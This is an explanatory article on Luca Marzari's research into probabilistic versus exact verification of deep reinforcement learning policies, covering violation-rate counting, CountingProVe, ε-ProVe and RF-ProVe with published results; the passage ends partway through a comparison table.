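# Luca Marzari's case for probabilistic over exact verification of deep reinforcement learning

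## Exact verification of robot policies and Marzari's objection to it, 2021 to 2023

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, before a network is used, that its output meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. The need is most pressing when the network controls a machine. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a network learns by trial and error to collect reward, and the trained network then serves as the robot's policy, which maps sensor readings to actions. A policy can do well in nearly every trial and still steer the robot into a wall on a rare combination of readings that testing may never hit. An exact verifier that runs to completion cannot miss that combination, because its answer covers every input in the set. A probabilistic verifier samples inputs and gives a bound on the share that is unsafe, along with the confidence that the bound is correct.

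Luca Marzari is a computer scientist who received a PhD from the University of Verona in 2026 and, according to Marzari's web page, has been a postdoctoral researcher at TU Wien in Vienna since April of that year. In a thesis and a series of joint papers, Marzari argues that exact verification cannot measure how unsafe a realistic policy is, and that probabilistic bounds are more useful evidence for such policies.

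### The yes/no question

One example is a small wheeled robot that measures its distance from obstacles with lidar, a laser sensor. Its policy scores the actions "forward", "left" and "right", and the robot takes the action with the highest score. If an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must not choose "forward".

To turn this rule into a safety property, an engineer specifies a set of inputs (the precondition) and a condition on the output (the postcondition). Marzari's thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives a version with five lidar readings on a scale from 0 to 1. The central beam reads 0.05 or less, its two neighbours read between 0.03 and 0.08, and the two outer beams read 0.95 or more, so there is free space to the sides. The goal may lie at any distance and in any direction. For all of these inputs, the higher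 of the scores for "left" and "right" must exceed the score for "forward".

The precondition defines a box in seven dimensions, and the verifier checks whether the box contains any input for which the network chooses "forward". Formally, let N be the network, P the precondition and Q the negation of the desired output condition. The verifier checks whether there is an x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If there is, it returns SAT and gives x as a counterexample. If there is none, it returns UNSAT, and the property holds throughout the box.

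A verifier is sound if it never declares a property safe when a violation exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. Exact verification needs both, and many fast methods are only sound. They pass the whole input box through the network layer by layer and compute an enclosure of the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from the box. The enclosure is usually too large. In a toy network from Marzari's thesis, the true outputs run from −33 to 18.9. Plain interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32, and CROWN, a method that bounds each neuron between straight lines, gives −42 to 24.3. If the property required an output above −40, it would be true, but neither enclosure could prove it. The usual remedy is to cut the box into smaller pieces and try again on each, which can restore completeness but takes many more computations.

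Most of these networks consist of ReLU neurons, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Deciding whether such a network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Once it is fixed which of the two cases applies to each neuron, the whole network becomes linear, and a standard linear program can find a violating input or show that this pattern of cases contains none. Checking one pattern is therefore quick, which places the problem in NP, but n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that no fast general method exists unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. They translated formulas of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into networks and properties. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues point out in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that this translation pairs each assignment that satisfies the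 formula with exactly one violating input, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

That claim is about the worst case. Within a given box, many neurons never switch between their two cases, so a verifier need not branch on them. Marzari's own joint papers have some of the evidence on how difficult verification remains in practice.

### Exact verifiers at work on trained policies

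*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) was a collaboration between Katz's group and the Verona group that included Marzari. The team studied a Turtlebot 3, a cheap research robot that had to reach a target without a map. Each policy had nine inputs (seven lidar readings plus the angle and distance to the target), two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons each, and three outputs, with fewer than 500 adjustable parameters in total. The team trained policies with three common algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept only those with a success rate of at least 96% during training. This left 260 policies per algorithm, or 780 in all, with similar success rates.

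The team then checked six properties on each. Three covered collisions in a single step. They required that the robot not move forward when an obstacle was straight ahead, or slightly to the left or right, and another direction was free. The other three covered loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever, either alternating left and right or turning full circles in one direction or the other. A loop involves several decisions, so the query needs several linked copies of the network, two for the alternation and twelve for a full circle in steps of 30°. To keep the links simple, the team set the angle between lidar beams equal to the turning angle, so that each turn shifts six of the seven readings by one place.

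Marabou, an exact verifier, ran the 4,680 queries with a limit of 12 hours on each. Of the 780 policies, 752 could collide in at least one of the three ways, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO. Trials on a physical robot confirmed that rejected policies misbehaved. The team also tried gradient attacks, which need less computation and follow the slope of the network's output towards inputs that cause violations. The attacks found 1,421 collision violations, while Marabou found 2,126, and a failed attack does not prove that no violation exists.

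In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to a capsule endoscope moving through a simulated colon. Marzari also includes this study in the thesis. The policy received the camera image as a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values and could steer up, down, left or right, or keep straight. Bright tissue means the wall is close, so each of four properties forbade steering towards one side when the squares on that side had brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the remaining squares were at 0.6 or below.

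The researchers trained 5,000 policies on the hardest of four colon models and verified the best 300 from each of two training methods, standard PPO and L-PPO. L-PPO adds a cost for touching the wall and tries to keep the total cost under a limit. Policies from both methods reached the end of the colon in every model, but the verifier VeriNet found that many could steer into the wall. The table shows how many of the 300 policies from each method could do so on each side.

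| Training | Up | Down | Left | Right | Policies that passed all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 300 | 246 | 80 | 167 | 0 |
| L-PPO | 221 | 198 | 53 | 161 | 3 |

In one case, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe action into a dangerous one. Corsi and colleagues call the three surviving policies completely safe. The policies do meet the four properties as written, but each property concerns one decision at a time, and meeting them does not prove that the capsule never injures the colon. All the trials took place in simulation.

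### Two complaints: cost and the missing measure

Marzari had used exact verifiers and found them useful before he objected to them. Part of his objection is computational. In his thesis, he writes that the number of activation patterns leads to hopeless running times or exhausted memory even on moderately sized networks, and that exact methods are often limited to small networks and simple properties. The colonoscopy study indirectly supports this. The camera image was reduced to 16 numbers partly because verification copes badly with full images, so the limits of exact verification shaped the policy before any verifier had run.

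Marzari's other objection would apply even if verification were instant. An exact verifier gives the same verdict, "unsafe", to a policy that fails at one point in the box and to one that fails in half of it. Marzari and colleagues wrote in 2023 that choosing the safest of several models is impossible with a SAT/UNSAT verifier once all of them have a violation. For example, all 300 standard PPO policies for the colon failed, so an engineer who had to use one of them would learn little from the verdicts about which to choose.

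An engineer can still use yes/no answers to count how many properties each policy violates, and Amir and colleagues compared their three training algorithms this way. They also used yes/no answers to measure how close to an obstacle a policy would still move forward. They ran a binary search over distances from 0.18 to 1 metre, down to a precision of 0.01, and almost all the searches ended within minutes. Binary search works here because the quantity is a single threshold, and each answer halves the range in which it can lie. It doesn't work for measuring the unsafe share of a nine-dimensional box, because the bad inputs may lie in many scattered pieces that no single threshold separates from the good ones.

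A measure for that share already existed, and Marzari did not invent it. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal verification of neural networks for safety-critical tasks in deep reinforcement learning*, introduced the violation rate as a way to evaluate policies that reward and success rate do not separate. They computed it with ProVe, a tool built on interval arithmetic, for mobile robots, robot arms and an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. In the notation from above,

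violation rate = |{x : P(x) and Q(N(x))}| / |{x : P(x)}|,

where the bars stand for the number of points on a fine grid or, for continuous inputs, the volume. A rate of zero on the grid corresponds to the old answer UNSAT. Everything above zero is information that a yes/no verifier throws away. Marzari and colleagues made the computation of this rate into a formal counting problem in 2023. They proposed to use the result for ranking policies, for guiding training and for estimating the chance of an unsafe action. The last of these uses needs care. The rate equals a probability only if inputs arrive evenly from the whole box, and a robot moving through a building does not meet its sensor readings that way. A large violation rate can sit in a corner that the robot never visits, and a tiny one on its daily route.

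Marzari's objection has to be taken from his written work, because the record of his talks consists of a few conference presentations and one announcement for a meetup in Verona. The announcement, on Meetup, presents formal verification as "a safety net against unexpected behaviors or vulnerabilities" and as a way to guarantee safety, stability and fairness. There is no hint of either complaint in it. An advertisement for a general audience is weak evidence of his considered view, but this one is consistent with his wanting to add to exact methods rather than discard them.

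### How far exact verifiers reach

The objection that exact verification takes too much computation is only partly right for the networks in these studies. Exact tools easily answered yes/no questions about one decision of a small policy, but they began to fail on questions about many steps. Marabou usually settled the single-step collision queries within seconds and the two-step queries within minutes. The twelve-step queries usually took hours and included all the timeouts, which made up 9.6% of all queries and about 29% of the 1,560 twelve-step queries. The objection is strongest for the violation rate, because computing it exactly takes a long series of yes/no answers on smaller and smaller pieces of the box.

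The tools have improved since. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classes Marabou and NeuralSAT as sound and complete. It gives α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl the same rating if the user combines them with exhaustive branching or a linear-programming solver. Marzari's list of publications shows that Marzari co-authored ModelVerification.jl. All four tools analyse one decision at a time, which the survey describes as the most mature kind of policy verification. But it still finds the trade-off between scale and precision especially acute for policies with many inputs.

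The field's annual competition shows the scale more concretely. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with a total of 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won and Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, so a competitive tool no longer takes years to build. The benchmark networks made only to test verifiers are tiny, the smallest with about 100 parameters. The aircraft collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu has 13,000, and the largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million.

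The last figure does not show how large a policy anyone can now verify, because a benchmark's presence in the competition does not mean that the tools solve it, and parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only a single pixel vary. The problem of the robot with an obstacle ahead has a small network but a wide box of inputs, because the goal may be anywhere, and a wide box lets more neurons switch on or off. Architecture also affects difficulty, and the vision-transformer benchmark uses models cut down to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify.

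Some developers of exact tools have meanwhile come to agree with part of Marzari's position independently. The developers of NNV, which took fifth place, added a method from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that derives bounds from sampled outputs. They say the method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Faster exact tools weaken the objection that exact verification takes too long, but not the objection that it gives too little information. Ladner and colleagues awarded ten points for a proof that a property holds and ten for a valid counterexample. A counterexample earned the same score whether it was the only input in the box that violated the property or one of billions.

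## Counting unsafe inputs, 2023

A yes/no verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but measuring the violation rate requires accounting for every input in the box. Marzari and colleagues defined this task in 2023 as #DNN-Verification, where "#" is the usual sign for a counting problem. The network and the property are given as before, but the answer is the number of violating inputs, the numerator of the violation rate. Teodora Baluta and colleagues had counted violations in 2019, but only for binarized networks, whose weights and signals take two values. Converting an ordinary network to that form generally changes which inputs violate the property.

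### The exact algorithm

The exact algorithm runs a complete verifier twice on the box, once to look for an input that violates the property and once to look for an input that satisfies it. If no input violates it, the whole box is safe and adds nothing to the count. If no input satisfies it, the whole box is unsafe and every point in it counts. If both kinds of input exist, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the process on each half. Once every piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, it adds up the points in the unsafe pieces.

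Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never give a negative output. A grid of inputs spaced 0.01 apart has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The algorithm finds that 8,951 of them violate the property, a violation rate of 87.7%.

The algorithm needs the grid to finish. The border between safe and unsafe inputs is usually slanted, and no finite set of axis-aligned boxes can exactly fill a region with a slanted edge. On continuous inputs, the algorithm would keep halving pieces along the border forever, but on a grid it stops at the latest when a piece holds a single point. The count is therefore exact only at the chosen resolution.

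The border also determines how much computation is needed. Pieces far from it soon turn out to be wholly safe or unsafe, and only the pieces that straddle it need further cuts. With d inputs and k grid steps per input, a border of ordinary shape passes through roughly k^(d−1) cells. At a spacing of 0.01, that is about 100 cells for two inputs and 100 million for five. Each call to the verifier has to solve an NP-complete problem.

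### Why the count is #P-complete

#P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where each proposed solution is quick to check. Here, checking a solution takes one run of the network. A #P-complete problem is in #P and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

Marzari and colleagues prove #P-completeness with Katz's translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each variable of the formula becomes an input that is 0 or 1. For each clause, a few ReLU neurons compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where the q's are the truth values of the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up these results, and an input counts as a violation exactly when the sum equals the number of clauses, that is, when the input satisfies the formula. The number of violations therefore equals the number of satisfying assignments,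 and Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting those is #P-complete. A translation that preserved only whether a solution exists would not be enough, because it could change the number of solutions.

In the thesis, Marzari states the theorem as #P-hardness, without the claim that the problem belongs to #P. The hardness result is the part that matters for running time. Neither NP-hardness nor #P-hardness depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. P versus NP remains open.

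In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an answer within a constant factor of the true count. Such an algorithm would have to return zero when the count is zero and a positive number otherwise, which would settle whether any unsafe input exists. The argument does not cover estimates that may be off by a fixed number of percentage points.

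### CountingProVe

Because exact counting over the whole box is so expensive, Marzari and colleagues proposed CountingProVe, a randomized algorithm that counts exactly in one small piece and scales the result up. It adapts an idea that Carla Gomes and colleagues published in 2007 for counting the solutions of logical formulas. One repetition works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs from the current box and keep the ones that violate the property.
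2. Choose an input dimension (the dimensions take turns) and cut the box at the median of the violating samples, so that each side holds about half of the violations.
3. Toss a fair coin, keep one side and discard the other.
4. After s such cuts, count the violations in the remaining piece exactly.
5. Multiply that count by 2^(s−β), where β is a small positive margin, and divide by the number of points in the original box.

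If every cut divided the violations evenly, the last piece would hold 1/2^s of them, and multiplying by 2^s would recover the total. The extra factor 2^(−β) lowers the estimate slightly. The algorithm runs t times with new random choices and reports the smallest estimate as a lower bound on the violation rate.

The proof does not need the cuts to be even. Take any one violating input. Wherever the cut falls, this input lies on exactly one side, and the coin keeps that side with probability 1/2. The input therefore survives all s cuts with probability 2^(−s). The same is true of every other violating input, so if v is the true violation rate, the average estimate is

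E[estimate] = 2^(s−β) · 2^(−s) · v = 2^(−β) · v.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The true rate is 2^β times the average estimate, so any one estimate exceeds it with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest of t estimates is too high only if all of them are, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt).

Marzari and colleagues set β = 0.02 and t = 350 in their experiments. A single repetition guarantees almost nothing, because its probability of error could be as high as 2^(−0.02), or about 0.986. With 350 repetitions, that limit falls to 2^(−7), or 1/128, so the lower bound holds with a probability of at least 99.2%. Uneven cuts cannot weaken this guarantee, but they can make the bound too low to be useful, because a single piece with few violations lowers the minimum.

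Marzari and colleagues get an upper bound on the violation rate by running the algorithm on the opposite property, which gives a lower bound on the safe rate, and subtracting that from 1. This upper bound also holds with a probability of at least 99.2%. They then state in a lemma that the interval between the two bounds is correct with the same probability, but their proof supports only 98.4%. Each bound can fail with probability up to 1/128, so the probability that at least one fails can be as high as 2/128. The "≥ 99%" in their tables is therefore slightly too high. Using 400 repetitions per bound instead of 350 would give 99.2% for the pair. The real failure rate is probably much lower, because Markov's inequality gives a loose bound.

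### Results

The table shows some of the published results. The first four rows are for random networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, which the team made for the test.

| Network | Inputs | Exact violation rate | Time | CountingProVe interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| Model_2_56 | 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
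| Model_5_09 | 5 | unfinished | 24 h | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
| Model_10_76 | 10 | unfinished | 24 h | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | unfinished | 24 h | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

The interval contained the exact rate for all three two-input networks. But those networks hardly need a special algorithm. The team's usual grid spacing of 0.001 gives about a million points for two inputs, and a computer can run such a small network on all of them in about a second. With five inputs, the grid has about 10^15 points, which is too many to check this way.

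The collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The property applies when another aircraft is far away and much slower, and it forbids the network from giving the advice "clear of conflict" the highest score. Across the 34 networks the team tested on this property, the interval averaged 2.83 percentage points in width and took about four hours to compute.

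Much of that width comes from β. Even with perfectly balanced cuts, the lower bound would be 2^(−β)·v and the upper bound 1 − 2^(−β)·(1 − v). The distance between them is 1 − 2^(−β), whatever the true rate v. For β = 0.02, this is 1.4 percentage points. In the team's tests on Model_2_56, with β = 1.5 and five repetitions, CountingProVe finished in 32 seconds, but the interval was 65 points wide, close to the 64.6 the formula predicts. A smaller β narrows the interval but needs proportionally more repetitions.

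A margin of 1.4 points matters much more when a policy is almost safe than when half the input box is unsafe. For the network ACAS Xu 3.3, CountingProVe took 245 minutes and returned an interval of 0% to 2.54% for the share of unsafe inputs. In the same paper, Marzari and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that this network has no violations. When there are no unsafe inputs, yes/no verification can be both faster and more informative than estimating their number.

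### A million random samples

There is a much simpler way to estimate a violation rate: draw inputs at random, run the network on each and report the share that violate the property. This is plain Monte Carlo sampling. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the share in n samples differs from the true rate by more than ε:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

For a million samples and 99% confidence, ε is 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points. The formula does not include the number of inputs or the size of the network, so ε is the same for two inputs as for two hundred. This does not conflict with #P-hardness, which concerns exact counts and here also rules out guarantees within a constant factor, because sampling gives only a fixed margin in percentage points.

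Marzari and colleagues ran this method to check a later tool. They drew a million samples for ACAS Xu 2.1 in 0.6 seconds on a computer with an Apple M2 chip, and 0.75% were unsafe. With Hoeffding's margin, the true rate is between 0.59% and 0.91% with 99% confidence. CountingProVe took 246 minutes on the same network and property, and its interval was about 14 times as wide, from 0.45% to 5.01%. The runs used different hardware, but that cannot plausibly explain a speed difference of more than 20,000 times.

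CountingProVe and plain sampling also give the same kind of guarantee, one that holds with a stated probability over the method's own random choices. CountingProVe already does most of what a Monte Carlo estimate requires before its first cut. For the ACAS Xu networks, the team used a sample of 3 million to find the median. The share of violations in a sample of that size would have given a tighter estimate of the violation rate than the finished algorithm did. In the published results, CountingProVe therefore has no advantage over plain sampling for estimating a violation rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

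In *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) concede that sampling is orders of magnitude faster than exact counting but argue that it can miss very small violation rates, which may matter when lives are at risk. In their test of a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, a million random samples contained no violation, while an exact count gave a violation rate of 0.00012%.

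The example is weaker than it looks. At that rate, a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average, and the chance of finding none is about 30%. A careful user who found none would report that the rate is below 0.00046% with 99% confidence, not that it is 0%. That bound is correct here. Ten million samples would almost certainly have included a violation.

The example also doesn't favour CountingProVe, which Marzari and colleagues recommend for such cases but did not run on this network. Its upper bound could hardly have been below 1.4%, and its median step would have had only a few violations to work with. The example does support exact verification, because no amount of sampling can prove that the rate is zero. Sampling also doesn't establish where the unsafe inputs are, a problem that Marzari's group took up next.

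### Faster exact counts

The exact count in that example came from ProVe_SLR, the new tool in the same paper. It still halves the box repeatedly, but replaces the slow complete verifier with fast bounds on the output. Like CROWN, it bounds each neuron between straight lines, and it checks many equal-sized pieces at once on a graphics card.

ProVe_SLR found the exact violation rates of three ACAS Xu networks in about 4.5 to 12 hours, while the older method had not finished after 24 hours. For three robot navigation policies with nine inputs, it found rates between 20.88% and 27.98%, taking three to four and a half hours for each. A larger navigation policy, with 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, had a rate of 22.13% and took 5 hours and 41 minutes. With ProVe_SLR built in, CountingProVe produced its lower bounds in 42 to 90 minutes instead of two to three and a half hours.

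These are exact measurements of how unsafe a policy is, which yes/no verifiers do not provide. The policies were the size of those that Amir and colleagues had verified. The results weaken the claim that exact methods cannot make such measurements, since they can for small policies if the user is willing to wait several hours per property.

### Branch and bound for probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, save time by computing guaranteed bounds on the violation rate instead of its exact value. Their algorithm also divides the box and bounds the output for each piece. The total probability of the pieces proved unsafe is a lower bound on the violation rate, and one minus the total probability of the pieces proved safe is an upper bound. The gap between the two is the total probability of the unsettled pieces.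 At each step the algorithm takes the most probable unsettled pieces, settles those it can and divides the rest, so the gap can only shrink, and the user can stop at any time.

The bounds hold with certainty, not just at some confidence level, because the method uses no random sampling. The only exception is rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, which the paper sets aside. The method also accepts non-uniform input distributions if the probability of a box has a closed form. This matters for robots because some sensor readings occur more often than others.

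Boetius and colleagues compared their results with the published results for ProVe_SLR. They used a desktop computer with a processor from 2013 and no graphics card, while the ProVe_SLR results came from a processor from 2022 and a modern graphics card.

| Network | Bounds after 1 minute | Bounds after 1 hour | ProVe_SLR, exact | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4.3 | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
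| ACAS Xu 4.9 | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| ACAS Xu 5.8 | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

All the intervals contain the exact rate, which is a useful check on both tools. The team did not run CountingProVe, but its published figures allow a rough comparison. For ACAS Xu 2.1, branch and bound gave guaranteed bounds of 0.17% and 2.07% after one minute, an interval less than half as wide as the one CountingProVe produced in four hours. For ACAS Xu 2.7, the one-minute interval, from 1.27% to 4.31%, was about as wide as CountingProVe's.

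The results were closer against ε-ProVe, a later sampling tool from Marzari's group. ε-ProVe computes an upper bound with 99.9% confidence, usually within about a minute. Boetius and colleagues compared it with branch and bound on 36 ACAS Xu networks. Branch and bound reached a tighter upper bound within a minute on 16 networks, and on 13 of those it took less time than ε-ProVe. ε-ProVe's bound was tighter on the other 20. The comparison covers only part of what ε-ProVe does, since it is mainly meant to locate safe regions, not estimate the rate.

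How well branch and bound works still depends on the number of inputs and the shape of the border. On two harder ACAS Xu properties, after a minute, the lower bounds were still 0% and the upper bounds were 87% and 58%. In a fairness test on US census data, the algorithm solved problems with up to seven input variables in under 30 minutes but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight. Boetius and colleagues did not test any of the robot policies from Marzari's experiments, which have between nine and 22 inputs.

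## Certifying safe regions by sampling, 2024 to 2026

An engineer may know that a policy fails on 2% of a property's inputs without knowing which ones. Retraining the policy to fix these failures requires examples of them. A shield, a program that overrides the policy before it does harm, can check the current sensor reading by running the network once to see whether the chosen action breaks the property. But to keep the robot from drifting towards readings where the policy fails, the shield has to know where those readings lie.

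Marzari and colleagues set out to list every region of the input box where the property holds, a harder task than counting. An exact list would also give the exact count, so the task is #P-hard too. Their tool ε-ProVe produces an approximate list by sampling.

### How ε-ProVe labels a box

ε-ProVe first reduces the network's outputs to one number that is zero or more when the property holds. For the robot with an obstacle ahead, this could be the higher of the scores for "left" and "right", minus the score for "forward". It then works through the input box as follows:

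1. Draw n random inputs from the box and run the network on each.
2. Take the smallest and largest results as an estimate of the reachable set.
3. If the smallest is zero or more, label the box safe. If the largest is negative, label it unsafe.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and repeat the process on each part.

The cutting stops at a minimum size, and boxes that are still mixed at that size do not go on the safe list.

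A sound method such as CROWN computes bounds that contain the whole reachable set, whereas ε-ProVe's estimate lies inside that set because a random sample rarely hits the extremes. ε-ProVe can therefore label a box safe even though it contains violations. The number of violations it can miss depends on the number of samples, n.

The statistician Samuel Wilks answered that question in 1942. Let R be the coverage level, the share of the box that the certificate should cover, and let t be the value that a share 1 − R of the outputs fall below. The smallest of n sampled outputs lies above t only if all n samples do, which happens with probability R^n. Otherwise, at most 1 − R of the box gives an output below the sampled minimum. If that minimum is zero or more, at least a share R of the box is safe, with

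confidence = 1 − R^n.

Wilks's formula, like Hoeffding's inequality, does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network. To illustrate the labelling step, Marzari and colleagues take two samples from a toy network, get outputs of 8 and 5, and declare the box safe. By Wilks's formula, two safe samples give only 1% confidence that the box is 99.5% safe.

For R = 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, one box needs about 1,380 samples. Certifying many boxes takes more samples per box, because each label is another chance of error. For 99.9% confidence that all the labels in a list of 10,000 are correct, each box needs about 3,220 samples, and the team used 3,500.

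The proof counts only the boxes that ε-ProVe returns, but it should count every box tested, because ε-ProVe can also mislabel a box that it should have split further. With 3,500 samples per box, the 99.9% confidence still holds for up to about 41,600 tests, so the error probably has little effect on the published results.

### Results on navigation policies and ACAS Xu

The hardest networks in the study were navigation policies with 22 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and five possible actions. For one of them, ε-ProVe labelled 64.72% of the input box safe in 60.6 seconds and returned this volume as 545 boxes. The safe rate estimated from a million random samples was 67.59%. For a second policy, ε-ProVe labelled the whole box safe after a single test that took 0.4 seconds, and the exact verifier VeriNet confirmed that the policy had no violations.

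On ACAS Xu 2.1, ε-ProVe labelled 97.47% of the inputs safe, while plain sampling gave 99.25%. Marzari and colleagues describe this as an underestimate of 1.81%. The gap is small compared with the safe region but larger than the unsafe region, which is about 0.75% of the inputs. A shield that intervened everywhere outside the safe list would cover 2.53% of the inputs, more than three times the necessary volume.

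The team also checked the labels against an exact count, using ProVe on all 252 boxes listed as safe for a small two-input network. Two boxes contained violations, at rates of 0.031% and 0.0488%. The paper gives the permitted maximum as 0.05%, but R = 99.5% permits 0.5%, so both rates were less than a tenth of the actual limit.

### What a "safe" label allows

Confidence is the probability that the sampling has not misled the verifier. The coverage level, R, limits how much of the box may be unsafe even when the certificate is correct. Raising confidence takes far fewer extra samples than raising R. At R = 99.5%, raising confidence from 99% to 99.9999% triples the number of samples, from about 920 to 2,760. Cutting the permitted unsafe share from 0.5% to 0.05% multiplies the number of samples by ten.

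This makes certificates against rare failures slow to produce. To show with 99% confidence that at most one input in a billion is unsafe, a verifier needs about 4.6 billion samples with no violations. At the speed the team measured for ACAS Xu, that would take about 46 minutes for one box and 79 days for the 2,462 boxes on the safe list of ACAS Xu 2.1. The 79 days don't include the extra samples needed for 99% confidence in all the boxes together.

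At the published setting, up to 0.5% of each "safe" box may be unsafe. For ACAS Xu 2.1, that is 0.49% of all inputs, so nearly two thirds of the network's violations could lie inside "safe" boxes without breaking the guarantee. A more extreme case is the small network in which a million samples had found no violation, although 0.00012% of its inputs were unsafe. ε-ProVe would label its whole input box safe in more than 99% of runs, and the certificate would be correct.

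The guarantee also allows the bad inputs to form a single solid block, which can be wide despite its small volume when there are many input dimensions. With 22 dimensions, a block that spans 79% of the range of each one fills only 0.5% of the box.

Marzari and colleagues also prove a limit on how much safe volume the list can miss. Every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε is the smallest side length a box may have, and d is the number of inputs. If the safe set divides exactly into boxes with sides of at least kε, the list covers at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it. The formula gives a guarantee only if k is 3 or more, so ε can be at most 1/3, since no side can be longer than 1.

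The theorem also requires R > 1 − ε^d, which makes the smallest box larger than the permitted error, so that the error cannot cover a whole box wrongly labelled "unsafe". With R = 99.5% and the five inputs of ACAS Xu, ε must exceed 0.347, and no value meets both requirements. Only the safety guarantee therefore applies to ACAS Xu. The paper does not make this calculation.

Taking more samples would not make the coverage guarantee useful for the navigation policies. With 22 inputs and ε = 1/3, each box would need at least 217 billion samples, and the theorem would then guarantee finding only one part in 31 billion of the safe volume. The theorem also assumes that boxes can fill the safe set exactly, which is impossible if the set has a slanted border. The evidence that ε-ProVe misses little is therefore experimental. Across the team's benchmarks, its lists of safe boxes fell short of the exact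 or sampled safe rate by 1.27% on average.

### Too many boxes

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For a policy with 22 inputs, halving the range of each input once gives about 4.2 million boxes. ε-ProVe makes at most 18 successive cuts, so every box it returns for such a policy spans the full range of at least four inputs.

Choosing the cuts well keeps the list shorter. The team's best rule is to cut at the input and position that best separate the safe samples from the violating ones, and it gave the 2,462 boxes for ACAS Xu 2.1. Cutting a randomly chosen input at the median of the safe samples gave 22,853 boxes, which covered only 83% of the input box. On a 22-input policy, the random rule had not finished after five minutes. Marzari concedes in the thesis that even with the best rule, ε-ProVe can run out of memory and return lists too fragmented to interpret.

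Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) address this problem with RF-ProVe in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. RF-ProVe replaces the single series of cuts with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random selection of the data. Each tree also cuts the input space into boxes, but in different places, so a region that one tree breaks up may be a single box in another.

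RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them and trains shallow trees on the results. From all the trees, it collects the boxes whose training examples all have the desired output. A box may meet this condition only because it contains few examples, so RF-ProVe draws about 1,380 new samples from each one and discards the box if any sample fails. Finally, it removes boxes that lie wholly inside others and uses a fresh sample to estimate how much of the target region the remaining boxes cover. If the coverage is too low, it starts another round.

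The thesis compares RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, a sound tool from another group. For each control task, the tools had to map the inputs for which a trained network prefers certain actions. The target coverage was 75% for the first two tasks and 90% for Dubins Rejoin, in which a simulated aircraft joins another in formation. The error is the share of the returned volume where the network does not prefer those actions.

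| Task | Tool | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
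| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
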